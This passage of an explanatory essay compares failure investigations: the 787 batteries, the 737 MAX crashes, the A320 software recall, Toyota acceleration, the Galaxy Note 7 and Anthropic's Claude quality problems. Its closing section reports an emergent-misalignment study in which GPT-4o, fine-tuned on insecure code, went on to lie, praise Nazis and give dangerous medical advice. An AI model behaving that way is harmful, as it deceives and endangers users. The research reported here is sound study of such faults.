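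The other seven cells kept their voltage. Cell 6, next to the failed one, had some heat damage but still worked. There was electrolyte inside the enclosure and brown residue at the vent under the aircraft, but the equipment bay was clean. The bureau judged that the battery could have supplied enough voltage to continue a flight. In the Boston and Takamatsu incidents, by contrast, all eight cells had heat damage.

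The measures meant to prevent overheating had therefore failed this time, but the damage stayed almost entirely within one cell. The bureau concluded that the insulation and the enclosure had both worked as intended. The evidence for the insulation is only moderately strong, because three of the six nail tests on the old design had also ended with a single failed cell, though the good condition of cell 6 strengthens it somewhat. The incident was a milder test of the enclosure than the one Boeing built it for, because the gas came from one cell instead of eight.

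Investigators took several of the surviving cells apart and found wrinkles, metal particles and a tiny deposit that may have been lithium metal. These cells had worked normally, so the bureau could not show that any of these caused the failure. It also considered the weather, because all three failures had happened in January. The NTSB noted that all three aircraft were based in Tokyo, the coldest 787 base, although less than a third of the fleet was based in Japan by 2014. If that share had been the same a year earlier, the chance that three unrelated failures would all involve Japanese-based aircraft was less than 1 in 27. That is suggestive, but investigators had many possible patterns to choose from, and the bureau could not explain how cold could have caused the short circuit.

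The bureau said that passengers' peace of mind required more reliable cells. It urged Boeing to keep examining the possible causes and speed up further design changes, but did not ask for another grounding. Boeing told the NTSB that it was revising the limit for charging at low temperatures to make internal short circuits less likely.

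## Acting on a single event: the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and the Airbus A320 in 2025

Regulators grounded the 787 after two battery failures. After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in 2018, and again after a brief upset on an Airbus A320 in 2025, they had evidence from only one event. They could not look for a pattern across batches or compare two sets of damage. The same-fix test did not help either, because any repair that would have prevented the single event passes it.

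In both cases, however, the suspect was software, and all aircraft running the same version have the same instructions, much as all copies of an AI model have the same weights. If investigators trace a failure to those instructions, they know that every copy has the defect, whereas with Takata's inflators they had to ask which ones did. Every copy will respond in the same way to the same inputs in the same state, but investigators still don't know how often the triggering condition occurs.

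This reasoning applies only to aircraft running the same software version. Ostrower (2026), in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions*, reports that US airlines have avoided updating the aircraft's flight-management software because of bugs, so two aircraft of the same type may run different programs. Mixed versions complicate a recall, but they let investigators compare groups of aircraft, much as they would compare production batches.

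### A system that relied on one sensor

The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the aircraft would feel like its predecessors and pilots would need little retraining.

MCAS used the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When this angle passed a threshold that depended on speed and altitude, the software moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and could do so again after the pilots had countered the movement.

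On 29 October 2018, the pilots of Lion Air flight 610 tried to counter MCAS as it activated more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The most detailed account of what Boeing and the FAA did next is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, so the internal documents and interviews the report quotes are more useful than its conclusions.

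### Pilots as the backup

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive. It required crews to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser if the stabiliser moved without a command and any of nine other signs appeared, such as disagreeing airspeed readings. The directive did not mention MCAS, because the agency had removed the name from a draft by its staff. The FAA's administrator later explained that the role of MCAS in the crash was still unclear at the time, and that a name missing from the manuals might confuse pilots in an emergency. Three days after the directive, Boeing described MCAS in a message to airlines, and most MAX pilots heard of it then for the first time.

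The FAA and Boeing treated the pilots as the backup for the single sensor. At a meeting with American Airlines pilots on 27 November, a Boeing official said the function and a trained pilot "are part of the system". Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's top safety official, later told House Committee staff that he had not seen the reliance on one sensor as a serious warning sign, because the flight deck was designed on the assumption that pilots would intervene.

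FAA guidance suggested that pilots would recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser in four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and considered the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA. During development, Boeing also judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one.

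Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, criticised the directive on different grounds. She told the committee that a failed sensor produces different cues from an ordinary runaway stabiliser, which would slow the pilots' diagnosis, and that the FAA had not required any training on MCAS. Her objection seems right, because even a crew that knows a procedure well can lose the aircraft if it takes too long to recognise that the procedure applies.

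### Fifteen accidents over the life of the fleet

On 3 December 2018 the FAA prepared a numerical estimate of the risk, using its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. An analysis of this kind multiplies three main quantities:

Expected accidents = hours the fleet will fly × failures per hour × chance that a failure ends in an accident

The FAA expected about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's life if nothing changed. This estimate became public at a congressional hearing a year later. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said the analysis assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly.

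Invented figures show how such a result can arise. Suppose 4,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 360 million hours in all. If a sensor fails in the dangerous way once every 240,000 hours, the fleet will have 1,500 such failures. Fifteen aircraft will crash if one crew in 100 then loses control, and 150 will crash if ten in 100 do. The number of crashes is therefore proportional to the assumed share of crews that lose control, which is also the hardest input to measure.

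Fifteen fatal accidents would be unacceptable, and the FAA agreed that the software had to change. But most of the 360 million hours were far in the future. With the same invented figures, a fleet of 350 aircraft, roughly the number in service in early 2019, would have about a 1.6 per cent chance of a fatal accident in 132 days. Boeing's representatives had told the American Airlines pilots that the corrections would take "maybe six weeks-ish". An official who believed both estimates could conclude that there was little risk in flying until the new software arrived.

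A simple count of the accidents gives a much less reassuring answer. If accidents occur at a constant rate per hour flown, the chance that the fleet flies less than *x* times as many hours before its second accident as it did before its first is

P = *x* / (1 + *x*)

Whatever the crash rate, there is an even chance of a second crash by the time the fleet has doubled the total flying it had done at the first. A regulator who knows nothing else about the rate can use this as a rough forecast. The MAX had its first crash after 17 months in service. If the fleet had grown steadily, its total flying would have risen with the square of time, and the 132 days between the first crash and the second would have added about 57 per cent to the total. The chance of a second crash in that period would be a little over one in three. Deliveries were speeding up, which would make the chance higher.

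The count leaves out everything engineers knew about the aircraft and any benefit from the November directive, and one crash is a poor basis for a rate. Even so, the result is more than 20 times the 1.6 per cent from the multiplication. A gap that large is a good reason to check the inputs to the multiplication, especially the one about pilots.

Indonesian investigators found that the same sensor fault had occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when the crew cut power to the stabiliser and landed safely. Two crews had therefore already faced the failure in service, and one had lost the aircraft. If each crew had only a 1 per cent chance of losing control, the probability of at least one loss would have been about 2 per cent. Both crews flew before the FAA's directive told pilots what to do, but the agency could have tested whether the directive made enough difference by putting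 ordinary airline crews in a simulator without warning them of the failure.

### The second crash, and the faults that were not shared

On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A false angle-of-attack reading had again triggered MCAS. Other countries' regulators began grounding the MAX, and the FAA followed on 13 March. The FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and limited how often and how strongly it could act.

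The sensors in the two crashes failed for different reasons. A repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor, and the airline's maintenance staff fitted it without discovering the error. The Ethiopian sensor failed shortly after take-off. US investigators suspected a bird strike, but Ethiopian investigators disputed this. Better calibration might therefore have saved the first aircraft but not the second. The shared cause was MCAS's response to the faulty readings, and checking them against the aircraft's other sensor should have prevented both crashes.

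Training is harder to classify. The Ethiopian crew cut power to the stabiliser but later restored it, and MCAS acted again. US investigators thought the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. Better training might have saved both aircraft, so it could arguably also pass the same-fix test. Captain Dan Carey, who then led the American Airlines pilots' union, told Congress that the single point of failure, Boeing's silence about MCAS and the lack of training had all been mistakes. But the crews' performance was not wholly independent of the design, because Boeing had asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the manuals.

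The House Committee concluded that the crashes did not result from any "singular failure". The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, placed part of the blame on certification, finding that the documents Boeing submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Both conclusions are compatible with a shared defect in the software, because they explain how the defect reached service. Even with the same certification process, Boeing could have prevented both crashes by having MCAS use the second sensor as well.

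### A drop of 100 feet

The A320 event did much less harm. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue flight from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air when its nose dropped without a command. The autopilot stayed engaged and corrected the flight path after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and diverted to Tampa. The drop slightly injured 18 passengers and four flight attendants, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings as reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website.

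The aircraft has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which help to control its pitch and roll. JetBlue told the FAA that ELAC 2 had caused the movement and that the airline had replaced the unit, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. The French agency BEA adds in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* that the drop probably occurred as control switched from one ELAC to the other.

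Airbus then tested possible causes of the movement on a simulator connected to real aircraft computers and hydraulic parts. According to *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian space-weather centre STCE, Airbus ruled out every scenario it tested except a *single event upset*, in which a high-energy particle strikes a memory cell and changes a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Well-designed systems detect or correct such errors, but Airbus was concerned that version L104 of the ELAC software might not do so reliably.

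On 28 November Airbus alerted airlines in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025). The problem was limited to L104 on one type of ELAC hardware. Airlines were to go back to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight, which Airbus estimated would take three working hours. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA made the change compulsory the same day. Until it made the change, an airline could fly an affected aircraft only to a place where the work could be done, without passengers and for no more than three flights.

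The problem potentially affected about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half the A320 fleet. Some could not load the old software and needed replacement computers. Fortune (2025) put their number at about 1,000, while industry sources quoted in Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025) implied that about a third of the affected jets would be out of service for longer. The work still went quickly, and on 1 December Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed it.

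### How well the radiation explanation has held up

Airbus (2025) said on the day of the recall that "intense solar radiation" might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. But STCE found no burst of solar protons in progress on 30 October and considers a cosmic ray, a particle from outside the solar system, a more plausible cause. If a cosmic ray was the cause, the upset did not require unusual conditions, because cosmic rays reach cruising altitude every day.

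The newsletter Visual Approach raised the stronger-sounding objection that nobody reported an ELAC pushing an aircraft's nose down when a severe radiation storm reached the Earth between 11 and 13 November, before the recall. Some experts thought the storm was the most significant event of its kind in almost 20 years, according to ESA's *When the Sun disrupts aviation*, and radiation at cruising altitude peaked at nearly ten times the usual level.

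The lack of upsets is weak evidence, however. If normal radiation caused one such upset across the whole fleet every six months, a full day at ten times the normal level would be equivalent to ten ordinary days, with only about a 5 per cent chance of an upset. The objection is stronger against a fault that is highly sensitive to solar storms than against a rare one that any stray particle could trigger.

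A more serious weakness is that Airbus reached its explanation by elimination, which can cover only the scenarios its engineers thought of. The Comet committee of 1954 had the same problem, and it had no comparable simulator. STCE also recalls a Qantas A330 that twice pitched down in 2008. Australian investigators considered a single event upset extremely unlikely and blamed a limitation in the flight-control software combined with false data from a sensor unit. That combination is closer to the MAX than to Airbus's account of the JetBlue flight.

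An engineer writing for Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club was surprised that the new software version, L104, had produced an upset so soon after its release. He thought this suggested that such upsets are fairly common and that most aircraft software withstands them. That would fit a defect introduced with L104, but he acknowledged the cause was still a guess.

Later official documents have been more cautious than Airbus's alert. In January 2026 the NTSB's preliminary findings described the ELAC software design only as a possible contributing factor. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order that July, described a computer malfunction in similar terms and did not mention radiation. It kept the ban on L104 but allowed airlines to install ELAC versions besides L103+. The investigation has confirmed the size of the drop and raised the injury count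 from an initial ten, but it has not confirmed the cause.

Going back to L103+ should remove any fault that arrived with L104, whether a particle, a timing error or something else triggers it, so the fix does not depend on the radiation theory being right. It would not remove a fault in the hardware or in code that both versions share. By removing L104 from the fleet, the regulators also lost the chance to learn from a second event in service, so investigators may never be able to say much more than they do now.

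### Why the weaker evidence led to the stronger action

Regulators had far better evidence of a dangerous defect in the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 than in the Airbus A320 in 2025, yet they let the 737 MAX keep flying. The table compares the evidence they had in the weeks after each event.

| | 737 MAX, late 2018 | A320, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm so far | 189 passengers and crew killed | 22 people slightly injured |
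| Evidence of the mechanism | Repeated MCAS activation on false sensor data | Elimination of other scenarios in a simulator |
| Remedy | New software, which Boeing expected in about six weeks | Earlier software, in about three working hours |
| Protection until the remedy | Pilots following an existing procedure | Aircraft stayed on the ground |
| Next expected event | Another crash, with a chance that depended mainly on the pilots | No published rate, but probably another mild upset |

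The cost of the remedy explains most of the difference. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates the labour at $255 per aircraft, or about $140,000 for the roughly 550 affected in the United States. The estimate excludes cancelled flights and parts, whose price the agency did not know. All Nippon Airways alone cancelled 65 domestic flights on the Saturday, according to Castanet's *Airlines work to fix software glitch on A320 aircraft*. The total was still far smaller than the harm of a crash, and EASA thought that in the worst case an unwanted movement could exceed what the aircraft's structure could bear.

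Under the earlier formula, stopping the fleet is justified when the probability of a shared defect exceeds *C*/(*C* + *H*). If stopping does a thousandth as much harm as continuing to fly with a real defect, that threshold is about 0.1 per cent. One unexplained drop of 100 feet, in an aircraft running software that differed from earlier versions, was enough to raise the probability above that threshold.

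For the MAX, the probability that every aircraft had the defect was close to 100 per cent, since Boeing had designed MCAS to use one sensor. *H*, the harm from letting the fleet fly until the new software was ready, was uncertain. With 173 people on board, the average for the two crashes, a 1.6 per cent chance of a crash in the 132 days means about three expected deaths, and a one-in-three chance means nearly 60. The cost of grounding the fleet was also uncertain, because there was no earlier version of MCAS to go back to and the grounding would have lasted until Boeing finished the redesign, which took far longer than six weeks.

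The FAA's decision in November 2018 is easier to defend than its decision to leave the arrangement in place. A short delay based on the manufacturer's assurance was at least arguable, although the agency should have named MCAS and required training. But the new software was not ready when the six weeks ended on 8 January 2019. The estimate of a small interim risk had depended on the interim being short, so by January, two months before the second crash, the FAA had good reason to reconsider grounding the aircraft.

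## Suspected single defects that investigators split into several: Toyota, Galaxy Note 7 and Claude

In most of the cases so far, failures that looked separate turned out to have something in common. In other cases, many people report similar trouble within a few months and a single defect seems the obvious explanation, but the evidence then points to several. This happened with Toyota cars that accelerated unexpectedly, with Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phone and, twice, with Anthropic's AI model Claude.

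### Toyota's electronic throttle under suspicion

On 28 August 2009 four people died near San Diego when a Toyota-made Lexus ES350 sped out of control and crashed. Investigators found a rubber floor mat melted onto the bottom of the accelerator pedal. A dealer had lent the car with a mat designed for a different Lexus, and another customer had complained three days earlier that the mat had trapped the pedal. The fullest account is NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011).

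In October 2009 Toyota recalled 3.8 million vehicles to replace or reshape their pedals, and in January 2010 it added 1.1 million more. It also recalled about 2.3 million vehicles that January, many of them already in the first recall, because friction inside one supplier's pedals could keep them from springing back. Toyota paid $48.8 million in civil penalties over the timing of its recalls, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2011).

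Many people doubted that mats and sticky pedals explained every case of unintended acceleration. Toyota had introduced electronic throttle control to the Camry in the 2002 model year. Sensors measure the position of the pedal, and a computer opens the throttle instead of a cable. Camrys from 2002 to 2006 had the highest rates of complaints about unintended acceleration. Congress held seven hearings in four months, and one witness, David Gilbert of Southern Illinois University, described how he had made some Toyotas accelerate by introducing electrical faults.

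NHTSA had examined Toyota's electronic throttle several times since 2004 without finding a defect, so it was now checking its earlier conclusions. In March 2010 it brought in NASA engineers.

### Sorting 3,000 complaints

NHTSA searched about 427,000 complaints and found 3,054 about unintended acceleration in Toyotas. Seventy-one per cent of these arrived after the October 2009 recall, and many described old incidents, so publicity explained much of the surge.

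Starting speed was more informative. Among complaints that made it clear, 68 per cent of incidents began at a standstill or below 15 mph, and these caused 85 per cent of the crashes. Drivers often said the car had surged as they braked to park. The long, high-speed incidents were rarer and usually began after the driver had pressed the accelerator hard and released it. The low-speed shares were almost the same across all car makers, at 69 per cent of incidents and 84 per cent of crashes.

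Older Camrys also fitted the low-speed pattern, but they had throttle cables, so a fault in an electronic throttle can't explain their crashes. Incidents in which the driver was braking or meant to brake at low speed made up 75 per cent of reported crashes in 1998 to 2001 Camrys and 85 per cent in 2002 to 2006 models.

The electronic throttle could still have caused additional crashes in newer cars. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy critical of the government's study, argued that Camrys with electronic throttles had drawn more complaints even before the publicity. This is a good objection to blaming all the complaints on news coverage, but the 2002 redesign also changed how the pedals felt. NHTSA found that the new accelerator needed less travel, sat closer to the line of the steering wheel and took somewhat similar effort to the brake. These changes might have led more drivers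 to press the wrong pedal, although the agency had no evidence that they did. The critics also thought the problem had several root causes.

### What the event recorders showed

Between March and August 2010 NHTSA inspected 58 Toyotas after reports of unintended acceleration. It relied heavily on event data recorders, which store a few seconds of readings from before a crash. Six cars had no usable data, and 12 incidents turned out not to involve unintended acceleration. Of the remaining 40, NHTSA attributed one to a trapped pedal and 39 to drivers who had pressed the accelerator by mistake, one of whom had probably pressed the brake as well.

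The recorder showed no braking in 29 of the 39 cases, and in another six the driver braked only in about the last second. The accelerator reading was steady or rising in 35 of the cases. In the car with the trapped pedal, the recorder instead showed a high, unchanging accelerator reading and the brake light on throughout.

The accelerator reading comes from the pedal's electrical signal, so a fault that imitated a valid signal would look the same as a foot on the pedal. But the brake reading comes from a separate switch, and it contradicts the drivers who said they had braked. NHTSA also found that 15 to 44 pounds of force on the brake pedal held its test Camrys stationary with the throttle fully open. If the drivers were braking, the brakes must have failed at the same moment as the throttle and left no physical evidence.

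The table applies the same-fix test to the causes the two agencies identified. A *brake override* is software that cuts engine power when the driver presses the brake.

| Cause | Typical circumstances | Specific repair | Would a brake override help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor mat traps the pedal | High speed, after hard acceleration | Shorter pedal and a secured mat | Yes |
| Friction inside the pedal | Pedal slow to return, usually at lower power | New or altered pedal | Yes |
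| Short circuit in the pedal sensor | Dead spot, then a jerk, as the driver presses the pedal | New pedal assembly | Seldom needed, because releasing the pedal closes the throttle |
| Driver presses the wrong pedal | Low speed, often when parking | None established | Usually not, because the driver isn't braking |

NASA described brake override as a broad defence against electronic, software and mechanical failures. It comes closest here to a common remedy, but it would not have helped in at least 29 of the 40 incidents.

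### "Not found" and "ruled out"

NASA's engineers analysed the 2005 Camry's software, exposed six cars from the complaints to strong electromagnetic fields and looked for faults that could open the throttle. They found no electronic fault that would cause a large opening on its own. They did find a *tin whisker*, a thin metal crystal that had grown inside one pedal sensor and connected its two signal wires. NHTSA identified only four complaints that involved or might have involved this kind of short circuit, and none of those cars had crashed.

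Two faults together could open the throttle wide without setting off a warning, but only if both had electrical resistances within a narrow range and occurred in the right order. NHTSA thought this very unlikely, because faults outside that range would be far more common and would leave a trouble code in the computer. Warranty records for Camrys from 2007 to 2010, in which a first fault could go unnoticed, contained 22 of the most relevant codes. If one double fault in a hundred escaped detection, the expected number of undetected ones would be only about 0.2, even if all 22 codes recorded double faults.

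The argument works only for faults that usually leave codes. A software error might stop the program that writes the codes, and NASA noted that Toyota's cars could not record the state of the software before an incident.

The 40 incidents also don't rule out a rare electronic fault. If such a fault caused 7 per cent of incidents like these, a sample of 40 would include none of those cases about one time in 20. NHTSA's sample also wasn't random, and it included very few long, high-speed incidents.

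According to IEEE Spectrum, NASA warned that its failure to find proof "does not mean it could not occur". Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood nevertheless announced there was "no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas". The evidence supported a weaker claim, that electronics were not the main cause and that nobody had traced an open throttle in a real crash to them.

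### The software testimony in Bookout v. Toyota

In October 2013 a jury in Oklahoma heard the opposite case. The plaintiffs included Jean Bookout and the representatives of Barbara Schwarz's estate, according to the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013). Their software expert, Michael Barr, had studied the code of the 2005 Camry. The code ran 24 small programs, called tasks, that were all meant to keep running. Barr argued that one changed bit in memory could stop a task, leave the throttle stuck open and prevent the fail-safes from acting.

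NASA's method could have missed this kind of error, since a dead task might leave no trouble code. Barr presented an example in which a car passed 90 mph during 30 seconds of unintended acceleration after a task died. But to explain the crash in the lawsuit, somebody also had to show that the task had probably died in that particular car, and the car kept no record of its software state.

Barr blamed the death of a critical "Task X", but a critique in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) argued that his account could not withstand technical scrutiny. Its author disclosed that several carmakers had hired his company since he reviewed the trial materials. Toyota lost the verdict and then settled, according to a car owners' forum thread, *After losing verdict, Toyota settles in sudden acceleration case*.

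The verdict and NHTSA's findings could both be right, because a civil jury decides what probably caused one crash, whereas NHTSA was trying to explain thousands of complaints. Even if Barr was right about the crash in the lawsuit, most low-speed crashes could still have been pedal errors. The two sides did disagree about whether the software could be trusted, and neither the verdict nor NASA's report settled that. This doubt is a good reason to fit brake override, which protects against a software failure that nobody has found, provided that the override doesn't depend on the task that failed.

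### Two suppliers, two kinds of battery fire

Samsung launched the Galaxy Note 7 worldwide on 19 August 2016. Several phones caught fire, and in September Samsung recalled the model, blaming batteries from one supplier. It gave customers replacement phones with batteries from another supplier, but some of the replacements also caught fire. Samsung then halted production and recalled every phone, as MIT Technology Review's *Samsung Explains the Details Behind the Galaxy Note 7's Fiery End* recounts. Fortune (2017) put the cost at $5.3 billion in operating profit.

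At that point it was natural to suspect a fault in the phone itself. Suppose that one battery supplier in a hundred ships dangerous cells, and that after the first fires the chance of a fault in the phone was only 5 per cent. Fires in the replacements would be almost certain if the phone was at fault, but only 1 per cent likely if they required a separate mistake by the second supplier. By Bayes' theorem, the replacement fires raise the probability of a fault in the phone to 84 per cent.

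Samsung's tests suggested the opposite. About 700 researchers and engineers reproduced the fires by testing more than 200,000 assembled phones and more than 30,000 separate batteries, according to Comms Business. Samsung (2017) presented the results with UL, Exponent and TÜV Rheinland, three outside firms that had run their own investigations.

Both batteries used in the Galaxy Note 7 failed through internal short circuits, but the causes differed, and fixing one would not have fixed the other. The first battery had a defect in its upper right corner that bent an electrode and weakened the separator, the layer that keeps the electrodes apart, as Newshub's *Samsung reveals inquiry findings into overheating smartphones* (2017) reports. The second had melted copper on the negative electrode. The Next Web's *Samsung blames Note 7 fires on two battery issues* (2017) describes the first as a design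 flaw and the second as a welding defect.

The Bayesian estimate was wrong because it assumed the second supplier had the usual one per cent chance of making a dangerous battery. A supplier that has to replace another's entire output in a few weeks may be much more likely to make a mistake. If its chance was 20 per cent, the probability that the phone was at fault falls from 84 to about 21 per cent.

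### What the two batteries may have shared

A rival explanation is that the phone's battery compartment was too tight and squeezed the cells. Samsung denied that the phone's design had contributed, according to PhoneArena's *Samsung announces final conclusions regarding the Galaxy Note 7 battery issues*. Testing batteries outside the phone was a good way to check this, because the compartment can't have caused any fire in those tests. But a tight compartment could still make a weak cell fail sooner.

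Samsung also set the target for the battery's specifications, and its mobile chief, DJ Koh, accepted responsibility for failing to identify and verify the problems before the phone went on sale. A demanding target could leave both suppliers with little room for error. This would be a shared cause at a higher level than the two defects, but it's hard to name a specification change that passes the same-fix test. A larger gap around the electrodes might have helped the first battery, but it's hard to see how it would have prevented bad welding in the second.

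Commentators cited by MIT Technology Review suggested that Samsung's management style played a part. If the rush to supply replacements caused the bad welds, the first defect also helped cause the second. That would not give the two defects a common origin, because the first supplier's corner defect existed before anyone needed replacements.

Samsung was right to withdraw every Note 7 even though the defects were separate. Each phone had a battery from one of two suppliers, and each supplier's batteries had a different fault, so any phone could have been defective. Nobody had yet identified the second fault, so Samsung would have been guessing again if it had released a third version.

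### Three faults behind the complaints about Claude

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude was giving worse answers. Some suspected that Anthropic had deliberately reduced its quality to cope with demand. Anthropic denied this in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and traced the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the model. The faults affected the Sonnet, Opus and Haiku versions of Claude.

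| Fault | Began | Affected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | 5 August | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | From 4 September, on every platform by 18 September |
| A wrong setting on the TPU servers made unlikely tokens probable | 25 August | Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | 2 September |
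| An error in the TPU compiler corrupted the choice of tokens | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4 | From 4 September, and 12 September for Opus 3 |

Anthropic did not publish the share of requests affected by the second and third faults. The second sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, which a deliberate attempt to save money would be unlikely to cause.

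The company also reported that about 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. This is consistent with the smaller percentages for the first fault because each person sends many messages. If 0.8 per cent of messages were misrouted independently, someone who sent 50 would have about a 33 per cent chance of being affected at least once. But the routing was "sticky", so a user whose first request reached the wrong server would probably stay there. This concentrated the misrouted messages on fewer people, who had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

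On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers then sent many more messages to the wrong ones. Complaints rose sharply, but the company did not at first connect them to the change. Users who blamed server load were close to one of the triggers, although they were wrong to think Anthropic intended the effect.

### How one repair exposed another fault

The third fault was in how Claude chooses each word. Claude calculates a probability for every candidate token and picks one at random from the most probable. Several chips share this work. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first, and the program sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic had noticed a form of this error in December 2024 and added a workaround.

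In August 2025 its engineers corrected the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding an error in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. For certain configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), the shortcut returned completely wrong results. The error was hard to reproduce because it depended on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were running. The Therac-20's protective circuits had hidden a software bug in much the same way.

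Diagnosis was harder because all three faults were present at once for about a week, and all three may have affected Sonnet 4. When Anthropic removed the second fault on 2 September, the stray characters stopped but the misdirected messages continued. *Model output quality* (2025), an Anthropic status log, shows that staff were still adding Opus 3 to the list of affected models on 12 September. Anyone who expected one repair to end the complaints would have concluded that the 2 September repair had failed.

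Some commentators saw the variety of hardware as a condition the faults shared. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports discussion of how hard it is to run one service on three types of chip. The variety may have made testing harder, but the second and third faults were both on TPU servers, and the first was an error in routing requests. Moving everything to one type of chip might have prevented the second and third faults, but would not obviously have prevented the first.

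The account comes from the company with the most to gain from denying a deliberate cause, and outsiders could not inspect the servers. It has some credibility because it includes specific dates, the company's admission that its tests had missed the problem, and a fault the company could not reproduce on Sonnet 4, but these details don't prove that the list of faults is complete.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

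Seven months later much the same thing happened to Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes a new wave of complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

1. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, so that Claude would spend less time thinking before it answered. It reversed the change on 7 April.
2. On 26 March it began deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The company fixed it on 10 April.
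3. On 16 April it told the model to keep its text short. A later test found a 3 per cent drop in performance, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that the model's weights had not changed. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" even though the models weren't to blame.

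This time the users who suspected a deliberate cause were partly right. Anthropic had knowingly chosen faster but slightly less capable answers, and explained the change in a message inside the product. But that decision can't account for the forgetfulness that began on 26 March or any problem that remained after 7 April.

All three changes were meant to reduce delay, cost or the length of answers, and at least two of the 2025 faults also involved attempts to make the system run faster. A rule against releasing such changes until a broad set of tests shows no loss of quality would be more useful than a ban on making the system faster. Anthropic adopted something close to this in April, including gradual release and a separate test of each line in the standing instructions it gives the model.

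### When different triggers are not enough

Any two failures differ in some way, so an investigator who looks hard enough can split almost any group. The sensors on the two 737 MAX aircraft failed for different reasons, yet one software change should have prevented both crashes. Different triggers are evidence against a shared defect only when the failures don't depend on the same weak point. In Toyota's case, the throttle responded correctly to the pedal, whether a mat held the pedal down or a driver pressed it by mistake.

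Onset dates are better evidence when each one matches a known change. Anthropic could compare the symptoms with its own dated record of releases. The timing of Toyota complaints to NHTSA was much less useful because it mostly followed news coverage.

A repair that stops only some of the failures is even stronger evidence of separate faults, provided that the remaining failures look different from those that stopped. If they look the same, the repair may have only partly fixed a single defect. When Anthropic restored the higher reasoning effort on 7 April, the forgetfulness continued until the separate fix three days later, as one would expect from two independent faults.

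Separate faults can still reach users through the same gap in testing. In September 2025 Anthropic announced more sensitive tests and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve its users. In March 2026 neither its tests nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the new problems at first. The earlier remedy targeted server faults, but the new faults were in Claude Code itself, and many employees were using a different version from the public's.

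## Experiments on whether one training fault produces many kinds of AI misbehaviour

AI researchers can test whether a suspected fault causes misbehaviour by training two copies of a model, one with the fault and one without it, and asking both the same questions. If only the copy with the fault misbehaves, the fault probably caused the misbehaviour. Researchers can also repeat the training with different random settings, called seeds, to check that the result was not luck. Air-crash investigators can't build two fleets that differ in one suspected defect and fly both to see which one crashes. The engineers who drove nails into 787 batteries used the same logic as the AI experiments but ran each test only once.

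### Insecure code and its controls

Betley and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The 6,000 examples paired programming requests with code that contained security holes, and none of the answers warned the user. Afterwards the model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread from a narrow trained fault to misbehaviour that nobody trained *emergent misalignment*.

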